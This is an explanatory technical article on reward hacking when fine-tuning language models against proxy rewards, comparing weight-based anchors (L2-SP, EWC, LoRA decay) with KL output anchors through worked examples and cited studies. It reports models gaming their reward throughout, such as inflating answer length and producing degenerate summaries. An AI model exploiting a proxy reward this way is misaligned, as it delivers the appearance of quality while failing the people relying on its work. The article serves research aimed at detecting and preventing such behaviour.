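# Weight anchors and output anchors when fine-tuning toward a proxy reward

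## Proxy rewards, flat directions and two ways to measure change

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a working model for a narrower purpose. Often that purpose is expressed as a reward, a score for each response the model writes to a prompt. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

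People want an accurate summary or a correct proof, but nobody can judge accuracy or correctness directly for every response in a long training run. Developers therefore distinguish the true reward, which is what they want, from the proxy reward, a measurable score that training maximises in its place. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) uses three kinds of proxy, each of which can be wrong for some responses: a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a fixed rule that checks the final answer, and a second language model acting as judge.

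Exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition that requires the true reward to fall. The usual precaution is an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weight anchor penalises changes in the weights, and an output anchor penalises changes in the probabilities the model gives to responses.

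### A summariser rewarded for length

In the classic case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model to predict which summary a person would pick, then fine-tuned a summariser to score well on that reward model.

To test what the reward model had learned, they had people make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the edited versions scored higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. There was no such gap when the edit lengthened the summary (89.2% for the reward model, 88.6% for people), according to an appendix breakdown whose figures for shortening edits differ slightly from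 those above. The reward model therefore mostly matched human judgments, with a slight bias toward longer summaries.

Some of that lean toward longer summaries is justified, because a longer summary can cover more. After correcting for length, people still preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before the correction.

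Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different strength of anchor, and had people rate the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. For a post about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of quite different posts share the same tics, and many end in "pls halp". Training had evidently amplified other errors besides length.

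Later work found a much stronger pull toward length in some settings. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fine-tuned a model on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, and saw the average answer grow from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% for a dialogue dataset and 53% for technical questions.

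Reward models do not all lean towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on grade-school maths problems, the reward model DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four reward models tested did better when the correct solution was concise.

Correcting a known bias in a proxy reward can push optimisation toward another that nobody is monitoring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an explicit penalty per token to counter length bias. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The same training without the penalty produced neither the more confident tone nor the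 drop in accuracy. This risk is much of the reason for wanting an anchor that works without a list of the proxy's faults.

### Curvature, and a direction in which nothing stops the optimiser

Two variables are enough to show what an anchor does. Let u stand for how much of the post's content the summary carries, and v for how much longer it is than the starting model's summaries. Both begin at zero. With invented numbers, suppose that

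- proxy reward = 2u − u² + 0.2v
- true reward = 2u − u² + 0.2v − 0.05v²

Curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which a slope changes. In u, both rewards have a curvature of −2. The slope starts at 2, shrinks as u grows and reaches zero at u = 1, where an optimiser stops even if nothing constrains it. In v, the proxy has zero curvature, so its slope stays at 0.2 however far v increases.

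A direction like v is a flat reward direction, one in which the proxy reward has little or no curvature, so that nothing in the proxy stops the optimiser from going far. "Flat" here means unbending. The direction can still slope, and the slope is what does the damage. (With many variables the idea is the same. One moves along a straight line through the space of all of them and asks how the reward bends along that line.)

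The true reward does curve in v. It peaks at v = 2, all the benefit of extra length is gone by v = 4, and beyond that each added unit lowers the reward by more than the last. The proxy lacks only the term that produces this curve, which hardly matters until v gets large. At the starting point the two rewards have the same value and the same slopes, so anyone who compared them on summaries close to the starting model's would conclude that the proxy was excellent.

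*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result about a proxy that counts only some of the attributes people care about and increases with each one it counts. If optimisation of such a proxy converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum. In that setting, the harm comes from resources moving from the uncounted attributes to the counted ones. In the summariser, brevity is the uncounted attribute.

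We now subtract a quadratic penalty, (λ/2)(u² + v²), from the proxy, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Setting the slopes to zero gives u = 2/(2 + λ) and v = 0.2/λ, so v now has a finite optimum for any positive λ.

| λ | u | v | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit | falls without limit |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 20 | 5.00 | −15.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.976 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
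| 0.1 | 0.952 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

From the weakest penalty to the strongest, v shrinks a hundredfold while u shrinks by about a third. The same penalty applies to both variables, but u already had curvature of its own and v had none. The penalty therefore affects v far more, and this selectivity is what makes an anchor appealing.

A finite optimum can still be a bad one. At λ = 0.01 the optimiser stops at a point where the true reward is very low. At λ = 0.1 the penalty contributes −0.05v², which happens to equal the term missing from the proxy, so the true reward is close to its maximum of 1.2. Nobody training a real model knows the size of the missing term or which directions it applies to.

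### Distance between weights and distance between outputs

In the example, the optimiser adjusts u and v, and the reward depends directly on them. In a language model, the optimiser adjusts weights but the reward depends on responses, so "how far the model has moved" can refer to a change in either.

Weight distance is the simpler of the two measures. It is the Euclidean norm of the change in the weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one weight changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest don't change, the distance is 0.5. It can be calculated without any prompts or responses, but it gives no information about what the model now does.

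For outputs the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q over the same outcomes y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y)/Q(y)].

Suppose the reference model, the frozen copy from which change is measured, writes a long summary half the time and a short one half the time. After fine-tuning, 80% of summaries are long and 20% are short. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The divergence between two identical distributions is zero.

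Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence from 0.19 to 0.22. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so KL divergence is not one. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners call it a distance anyway.

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A shift of 0.19 nats at every token of a 40-token summary would add up to a little under 8 nats. By comparison, the larger fine-tuned summariser of Stiennon and colleagues ended up 14 nats from its starting point, and the one that wrote about the gymnastics "dude" was at about 250 nats.

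The two measures meet in the Fisher information, a matrix F that records how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the usual definition. Draw an output from the model, find how the logarithm of its probability changes with each weight (a vector of slopes), multiply that vector by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average over outputs and inputs. Then, for a small change Δ in the weights,

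KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

that is, half of the change in weights times F times the change in weights.

This follows from expanding the divergence in powers of Δ. The constant term is zero because a distribution does not diverge from itself. The first-order term is also zero because the divergence is never negative, so it has its minimum at Δ = 0, where a smooth function has zero slope. The first remaining term is quadratic, and F is its curvature. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) agree to this order, so *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) can treat the square root of twice the KL divergence as a proper distance between very close parameter settings.

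Suppose the short-or-long summariser has a single weight w that sets the probability p of a long summary through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then F is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 at w = 0, where the two lengths are equally likely. For a move to w = 0.2, the formula predicts a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0050 nats, and the exact figure is 0.00498. The formula is accurate only near the starting weights, and fine-tuning can move further than that. Reaching 80% long summaries, for example, requires w = 1.39, where the formula gives 0.24 nats against a true 0.19, an overestimate of about a quarter.

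The same small step can also matter much less from a different starting point. If the summariser already wrote long summaries 99% of the time, F would be about 0.01, and moving w by 0.2 would change the output distribution by roughly a twenty-fifth as much. In a model with billions of weights, the effect also depends on the direction of the step, so two moves of equal length can have very different effects on behaviour. Because F averages over inputs, a direction that looks harmless on one set of prompts may not be harmless on another.

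### Two meanings of "flat"

In optimisation, "flat" often describes something desirable, and Ackermann and colleagues use it that way. They call a maximum of the reward flat if every perturbation of the weights up to some fixed size lowers the expected reward by no more than some fixed amount. They argue that exploitation often occurs at sharp peaks of the proxy, and propose steering training toward flat maxima as a remedy. Their term describes a point where training might end up, whereas a flat reward direction is a direction along which the proxy does not curve.

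Both kinds of flatness can occur at the same point, even when the true reward there is low. In the table's second row, the optimiser stops at v = 20. Moving v by one unit in either direction changes the proxy reward by 0.2 out of 5, so the point looks stable in that variable, but the true reward there is −15. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour "flat but incorrect maxima", though they did not see this happen in their experiments. In the rest of this discussion, "flat direction" means missing curvature in the proxy, and "flat optimum" means robustness to perturbation.

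### Which distance to penalise

Lambert describes an output anchor, a KL penalty against a reference model, as the most popular choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. But Ackermann and colleagues point to recent training runs with rule-based rewards that dropped the penalty because it slows learning and may not improve the result.

The standard argument for the output anchor is that it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are most trustworthy. Stiennon and colleagues make this argument, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) repeats it. The argument is sensible, but staying close does not guarantee moving in the right direction. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the KL penalty on WebGPT, average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, near where it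 had started. The gain in reward shrank to about a quarter of what it had been, and about 85% of the remaining gain still came from length.

Choosing an anchor requires knowing which directions it restricts, as well as how strongly. The first question is which distance, in weights or in outputs, restricts movement along the flat directions where the proxy is wrong while leaving the useful directions free. The second is whether experiments that measure the true reward support the answer.

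## Building an anchor on the weights

The simplest weight anchor applies the quadratic penalty from the two-variable example to every weight in the model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Let θ be the current weights, θ₀ the initial ones and δ = θ − θ₀ the change. Training then maximises

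proxy reward − (α/2)‖δ‖²,

where α sets the strength. The penalty adds −αδ to the gradient, so it pulls each weight back toward its own starting value, like a spring, in proportion to how far that weight has moved.

Computing δ requires a frozen copy of θ₀, which takes 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. The training program only has to subtract this copy from the current weights and doesn't need to run it on any prompt. Li and colleagues report that the extra arithmetic is under 1% per step for ResNet-101, an image classifier.

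They also worked out where training settles, treating the objective as quadratic. In a direction with curvature h, the weights move a fraction h/(h + α) of the way from the start to the unpenalised optimum. With α = 0.1, they move 95% of the way when h = 2 and 9% when h = 0.01. A direction with no curvature has no optimum, and there the weights stop at a distance of slope/α from the start, as v did in the summariser.

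Li and colleagues measured forgetting by fine-tuning image classifiers on a new task and then retesting them on the old one. Fine-tuning on indoor scenes lowered accuracy on the old task by 24.1 percentage points with ordinary weight decay and by 5.3 with L2-SP. Accuracy on the new task was also higher with L2-SP (84.2% against 79.6%). These results are good evidence that L2-SP preserves a model's existing abilities. They are only indirect evidence about exploitation, because the labels were correct and so there was no faulty proxy to exploit.

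### Why Adam needs a separate step

Plain gradient ascent (called SGD when each step uses a random batch of data) moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about one learning rate per step, whether the gradient is large or small.

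Under Adam, a penalty inside the objective anchors the weights unevenly, because Adam divides the penalty's pull on each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Suppose two weights have each moved by 0.001, and one typically has gradients 100 times larger than the other. The penalty should pull both back equally, but Adam divides the pull on the weight with larger gradients by a number 100 times larger, so the anchor holds that weight a hundredth as firmly. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) identified this problem for penalties that pull weights toward zero, and proved that no single penalty coefficient reproduces a uniform pull under an optimiser of this type.

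Their remedy carries over to L2-SP. Adam takes its step using the reward alone, and a second step then shrinks the displacement:

δ ← (1 − ηλ)δ,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, use this form when they fine-tune all of a model's weights. They warn that λ here is not comparable with the same number in a loss, because it competes with Adam's rescaled steps.

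If the reward pushes a weight steadily in one direction, Adam moves the weight by the learning rate η at each step, and an anchor of strength λ pulls it back by ηλδ, where δ is its distance from its starting value. The two balance at δ = 1/λ, but the weight needs roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to get near that limit. After T steps it has moved (1 − e^(−ηλT))/λ. Without an anchor, it would move 0.001 in 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

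| λ | Limit, 1/λ | Distance after 1,000 steps | Reduction due to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00100 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00095 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00063 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00010 | 90% |

Feng and colleagues tried L2 strengths (λ) from 10 to 1,000, at learning rates 30 to 200 times higher than the one in the table. Someone who copied their λ into a reinforcement learning run with a low learning rate would get a much weaker anchor.

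The separate step shrinks every weight's displacement by the same fraction, but the reward required to justify moving a weight varies. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if Adam's divisors stayed fixed, the step would be equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each squared displacement by that weight's typical gradient size. Moving a weight with large gradients therefore requires a larger gain in reward. In practice the divisors change during training, so the equivalence is only approximate.

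### Ordinary weight decay pulls toward zero

AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's version of Adam, applies the separate step to the weights themselves: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ. This is weight decay. It pulls the weights toward zero, not toward the starting model, although people sometimes count it as an anchor because it appears in the same place in the code.

Weight decay also does very little at the learning rates common in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay for language-model training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁷, and 1,000 steps shrink them by about 0.01%. Over those steps, decay removes at most 0.01% of whatever change the reward has produced.

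For comparison, Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far the weights of publicly released models moved at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning stages moved them by about 0.05% to 0.15% of their norm, and supervised fine-tuning by about 15%. The shrinkage from decay is thus a fifth to a fifteenth of the movement from reinforcement learning, and it moves the model away from θ₀.

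Many training programs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding then erases a change of one part in ten million unless the program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

Reinforcement learning recipes seem to have inherited weight decay from earlier stages of training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe that optimisation practice in reinforcement learning largely follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise describes AdamW, including its decay, as "inherited essentially unchanged" into training with rule-checked rewards. The objective in that paper keeps the model close to a reference through its outputs, not its weights.

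Explicit constraints on the weights appear mostly in research. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They found that the main directions of the weight update shift much more in runs that hack the reward than in clean runs, so they project each gradient onto a trusted subspace. This limits the direction in which the weights move, whereas L2-SP limits how far they move. On mathematical reasoning, the method delayed the exploitation of shortcuts but did not prevent it.

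### LoRA, where decay pulls toward the original model

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it:

W = W₀ + ABᵀ,

where A and B are thin matrices with r columns each. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the two factors contain 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA to run the reinforcement learning stage on a 7-billion-parameter model with two GPUs instead of eight, training about 0.2% of the parameters. The frozen W₀ also serves as the reference copy, so a weight anchor needs no extra memory.

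One factor starts at random values and the other at zero, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the original. Decay on the factors shrinks their product, so the same optimiser setting that pulls the weights toward zero in full fine-tuning now pulls them toward their original values.

The penalty has an unusual shape. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple one-direction pieces, each with a size called a singular value, and the number of non-zero pieces is the matrix's rank. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖∗, is the sum of the singular values. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, set out the equivalence, which *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) had also stated: minimising

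loss + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

gives the same solution as minimising

loss + λ‖ABᵀ‖∗, with the rank of ABᵀ at most r.

The case r = 1 shows why. To build an addition of size s, the two factors must have lengths a and b with ab = s. The penalty (a² + b²)/2 is lowest when a = b = √s, where it equals s. With more columns, the penalties for the separate pieces add up. The factors may be unbalanced at first, but *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) proves that gradient-based training closes the gap between the two penalties exponentially fast.

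The L2-SP penalty on the same piece is s²/2. Its pull weakens as the piece shrinks, so it makes every piece smaller but removes none. The nuclear norm pulls with constant force, so it can remove small pieces. In Kim and colleagues' test on a sentiment-classification task, the maximum rank of the best solution fell from 749 with no penalty to 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.1.

Feng and colleagues measured the same contrast in a 4-billion-parameter language model. An L2 penalty on the factors of a rank-256 LoRA cut the update's effective rank, a count of directions weighted by their size, from 9.0 to 1.1. In full fine-tuning, L2-SP left the effective rank at about a thousand.

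Concentrating the change into one direction may not be safe. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number sequences from a second model that had been instructed to love cats. A rank-128 LoRA trained on 10,000 sequences showed no preference for cats. When they added an L2 penalty on the LoRA factors, the model named the cat as its favourite animal 78% of the time, and a single direction in each weight matrix accounted for most of the effect. This experiment used supervised imitation rather than a reward, but a simple exploit, such as a general lean toward long answers, could plausibly also fit into one or two directions, and the nuclear-norm penalty on it would be small.

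Neither the rank limit nor the weight decay in the LoRA anchor is strong by default. The rank limit restricts how many directions a change can use, but it doesn't limit the size of the change, even at rank 1. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and the usual decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps of decay shrink each LoRA factor by about 1% and their product by about 2%. Sun and colleagues nevertheless suggest that LoRA regularises enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary.

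### Fisher-weighted penalties

L2-SP charges the same for moving a weight that hardly affects the outputs as for moving one that matters a great deal. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gives each spring its own stiffness:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢδᵢ²,

where Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. The diagonal needs no matrix products: one squares each weight's log-probability gradient, averages the squares over responses from the starting model, and stores the averages with θ₀.

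The penalty needs as much storage as two extra copies of the weights, or 28 GB for the 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per number. It approximates an output anchor without running a reference model during training. It has the same form as ½δᵀFδ, the small-step approximation to the KL divergence, but without the off-diagonal terms of F. The full F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels scrambled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform L2 penalty protected them much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next one. EWC allowed the network to learn new tasks while retaining the earlier ones.

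Other comparisons give mixed results on how much the stiffnesses help. Li and colleagues found that the Fisher version gave their image classifiers no gain on the new task and only a slightly smaller drop on the old one (4.9 points instead of 5.3 on the scenes task). But *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports significantly better results with Fisher weights than without. It also shows that Adam's running average of squared gradients can stand in for the Fᵢ, which removes the need for a separate estimation step. In reward training, that average would have to come from the earlier stage that produced the starting model, because Adam's new averages track gradients of the reward.

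The penalty strength λ needs tuning over a wide range. *GAIN* (2026) applied EWC with LoRA to GPT-2 Large over a sequence of text domains. Forgetting was 3.3% at λ = 10³. At λ = 10⁵, performance on earlier domains improved by 11.7%, but the model adapted less well to new ones. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) also combines EWC with LoRA, using a single accumulated penalty for all previous tasks. If the Fisher information is measured on a freshly initialized LoRA, the penalty doesn't constrain one of the two factors. While one factor is zero, changing the other has no effect on the outputs, so the other's measured Fisher information is exactly zero.

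A larger weakness is that the diagonal formula drops the off-diagonal terms, which describe how weights act together. Suppose the summariser's probability of writing a long summary depends on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂, and that both start at zero. Every entry of F is then 0.25. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 nats. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the probability unchanged, so the divergence is zero. The diagonal formula gives 0.0025 nats in both cases, which underestimates the first divergence and overestimates the second. With a thousand weights acting together, it can underestimate the divergence by a factor of up to a thousand.

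Trained updates are close to this bad case. Shiromani computed the Fisher penalty for released weight changes with the full matrix and with only its diagonal. For the reinforcement learning stages, the full-matrix penalty was roughly 260 to 1,200 times larger. Multiplying λ by several hundred would correct the average but make the penalty several hundred times too large for harmless moves.

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) develops a compromise that stores two smaller matrices per layer. This keeps the interactions between weights within each layer but ignores those between layers. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the same approach to methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA.

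### Anchoring without a penalty

Stopping training early limits how far the weights move. In the two-variable example, T steps of plain gradient ascent with step size η bring the flat variable v to 0.2ηT, the same value it would reach under a quadratic penalty of strength 1/(ηT). The curved variable u quickly reaches 1 and stays there. Stopping at ηT = 10 gives u = 1 and v = 2, where the true reward is at its maximum of 1.2. Continuing to ηT = 100 gives v = 20 and a true reward of about −15.

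Early stopping favours movement along curved directions over flat ones, as L2-SP does, but needs no stored copy of the starting weights during training. A lower learning rate has the same effect for a fixed number of steps. Adam weakens this selectivity because it moves a weight with a small, steady gradient about as fast as one with a large gradient. Someone also has to score checkpoints with a better measure than the proxy reward to decide when to stop, since the proxy reward is still rising at that point.

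Low numerical precision can act as an unintended anchor. Shiromani trained a half-billion-parameter model in bf16 without a 32-bit master copy and found that, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, rounding froze 99% of the weights. At the two lower learning rates tested, restoring the master copy let the model move 1.5 to 14 times further. A team that corrects its precision settings may therefore loosen the anchor without noticing.

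The choice of optimiser matters too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD matched or beat AdamW in reinforcement learning while changing fewer than 0.02% of the parameters.

Interpolation works after training is over. Given initial weights θ₀ and finished weights θ, one forms

(1 − a)θ₀ + aθ

for several values of a between 0 and 1, tests each resulting model and keeps the best. It takes two checkpoints on disk and no further training. Going halfway back halves the weight distance and, where the quadratic approximation holds, cuts the KL divergence by three-quarters. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared interpolation with early stopping, weight penalties and LoRA as remedies for forgetting, and favoured interpolation.

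Unlike L2-SP, interpolation shrinks every direction by the same fraction. If the summariser ends at u = 0.995 and v = 20, the best point on the line back to the start has a true reward of only 0.43, because undoing the excess length also undoes most of the gain in content. Real rewards are not quadratic in the weights, so the method may do better in practice, but its formula does not identify the directions where the proxy was wrong.

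### Setting the strength from a short run

A short run without any penalty supplies the numbers needed to choose λ. The run should use the intended optimiser, learning rate, batch size and precision, since these affect how far the weights move.

1. Train for a few hundred steps and record ‖δ‖/‖θ₀‖ at regular intervals.
2. Once the first few dozen steps are over, note how much this distance grows per step. Call the growth g.
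3. Choose a maximum distance D. Ideally, this is the distance at the last checkpoint where the true reward was still improving, which may require a longer run.
4. For the separate-step form of L2-SP, set λ = g/(ηD), the value at which the pull at distance D cancels the growth.

Suppose the learning rate is 10⁻⁶ and the model moves by 0.02% of its norm in 200 steps, so g is 10⁻⁶. Without an anchor, it would move about 0.1% in 1,000 steps, which is within Shiromani's range for reinforcement learning. To cap the distance at 0.05%, λ should be 10⁻⁶/(10⁻⁶ × 0.0005) = 2,000. The model would then approach the cap with a time constant of about 500 steps and be 86% of the way there after 1,000. A cap of 1% would have little effect on this run, because it is about ten times the distance the model would move without an anchor.

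When the penalty is part of the objective and the optimizer is plain SGD, the corresponding rule is α = (size of the reward gradient)/(distance), with the distance in absolute units. The gradient should be averaged over many batches, because a single batch's gradient is mostly noise. For EWC, the short run can also be used to measure the actual KL divergence from the starting model. Dividing that by ½ΣFᵢδᵢ² gives the factor by which the diagonal formula underestimates the divergence for the changes this reward produces.

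The rule assumes that the weights drift steadily. If successive steps largely cancel, distance grows more slowly than the number of steps and the rule sets λ too high, so a second short run with the penalty switched on is worth doing. One can also drop λ and impose a hard limit by rescaling δ to the chosen distance whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds it. The limit is easier to interpret, but it has no effect until the model reaches it.

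## Building an anchor on the outputs

An output anchor leaves the weights free to move and penalises the change this makes in the model's responses. Let π(y) be the probability that the current model gives to a response y, and π₀(y) the probability under the reference model. For each training prompt, the objective is

expected proxy reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a β copied from a run with a differently scaled reward means little.

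### The exact optimum

The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the model's own responses. The objective is therefore the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where r(y) is the proxy reward. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

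β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*. Under π*, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then renormalised.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 1%, and the proxy reward for that answer is 5 higher than for any other.

| β | Multiplier, exp(5/β) | Probability at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
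|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The divergence cannot go much higher in this example, because making a 1% answer certain gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. This maximum grows only logarithmically as the answer gets rarer. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million, it is 13.8 nats, and at β = 0.05 a reward advantage of 0.7 is enough to raise that answer's probability to about 50%. Small reward differences also have large effects when β is small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that at β = 0.001, which it describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by more than 10⁴³.

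For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and the odds at the optimum are

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If two responses have equal proxy reward, the last factor is 1 for any value of β, so at the exact optimum they keep the odds they had under the reference model. For example, if the reference model writes a casual summary three times as often as a formal one and the two score the same, the optimal model also writes the casual one three times as often.

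The result is different in a direction where the proxy reward has a slope but no curvature, such as length in the two-variable summariser. Each extra unit of length adds 0.2 to the proxy reward, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies a summary's odds by e², or about 7.

The contrast with unanchored training is especially clear when an answer checker gives rewards of 0 or 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example with five possible outputs, of which three are correct and have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the first correct output scores as well as one that spreads its answers over all three. With a penalty, the optimal probabilities for the three correct outputs approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 as β shrinks toward zero, which are their reference probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

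### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which text to write and exp(r/β) as evidence. The optimum π* is then the posterior, and training approximates it.

Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of being inoffensive to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each approved the text. A small β may therefore treat a single proxy score as much stronger evidence than it is.

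On the Bayesian view, fine-tuning can fail because a wrong proxy makes the target wrong, or because training doesn't reach the target. Better optimisation helps only with the second problem. Korbak and colleagues also argue that a penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward, since without one the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

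### Why training may not get there

The optimum is a distribution over every possible response, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces it. Training then has to end at a different distribution, which can be a poor one if β is small. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the five-output example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps almost the right balance among the correct outputs. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single output with probability 0.88. Putting these numbers into the objective shows that the second candidate scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, because the extra 5 points of correctness then outweigh the penalty for the extra 0.78 nats of divergence.

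When β is small, the penalty also does little to preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses. Suppose chance in the sampling has raised the odds of one correct answer over another to ten times their value in the reference model. At β = 0.001, the penalties on the two answers differ by 0.001 × log 10, or 0.0023. With rewards of 0 and 1, the noise in a batch can easily hide that difference. Shared weights add to the problem, because an update that favours one response changes the probabilities of others. Responses that the model never samples during training provide no signal.

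GX-Chen and colleagues attribute more of the lost variety to the optimum itself. Where rewards differ slightly and β is small, the optimum already concentrates on the top-scoring response. Where rewards are equal, it favors some responses over others as much as the reference model does. Both accounts are consistent with the formula, and they apply to different runs. Because a run's β does not show whether the model kept its original odds, judging an anchor requires comparing the trained model's responses with the reference model's.

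### Which way round to measure the divergence

KL(π‖π₀) averages over the trained model's responses and is largest when the trained model often gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. KL(π₀‖π) averages over the reference model's responses and is largest when the trained model rarely gives them any more. Most authors call KL(π‖π₀) the reverse KL and KL(π₀‖π) the forward KL, but some swap the names, so it is safer to check the formula.

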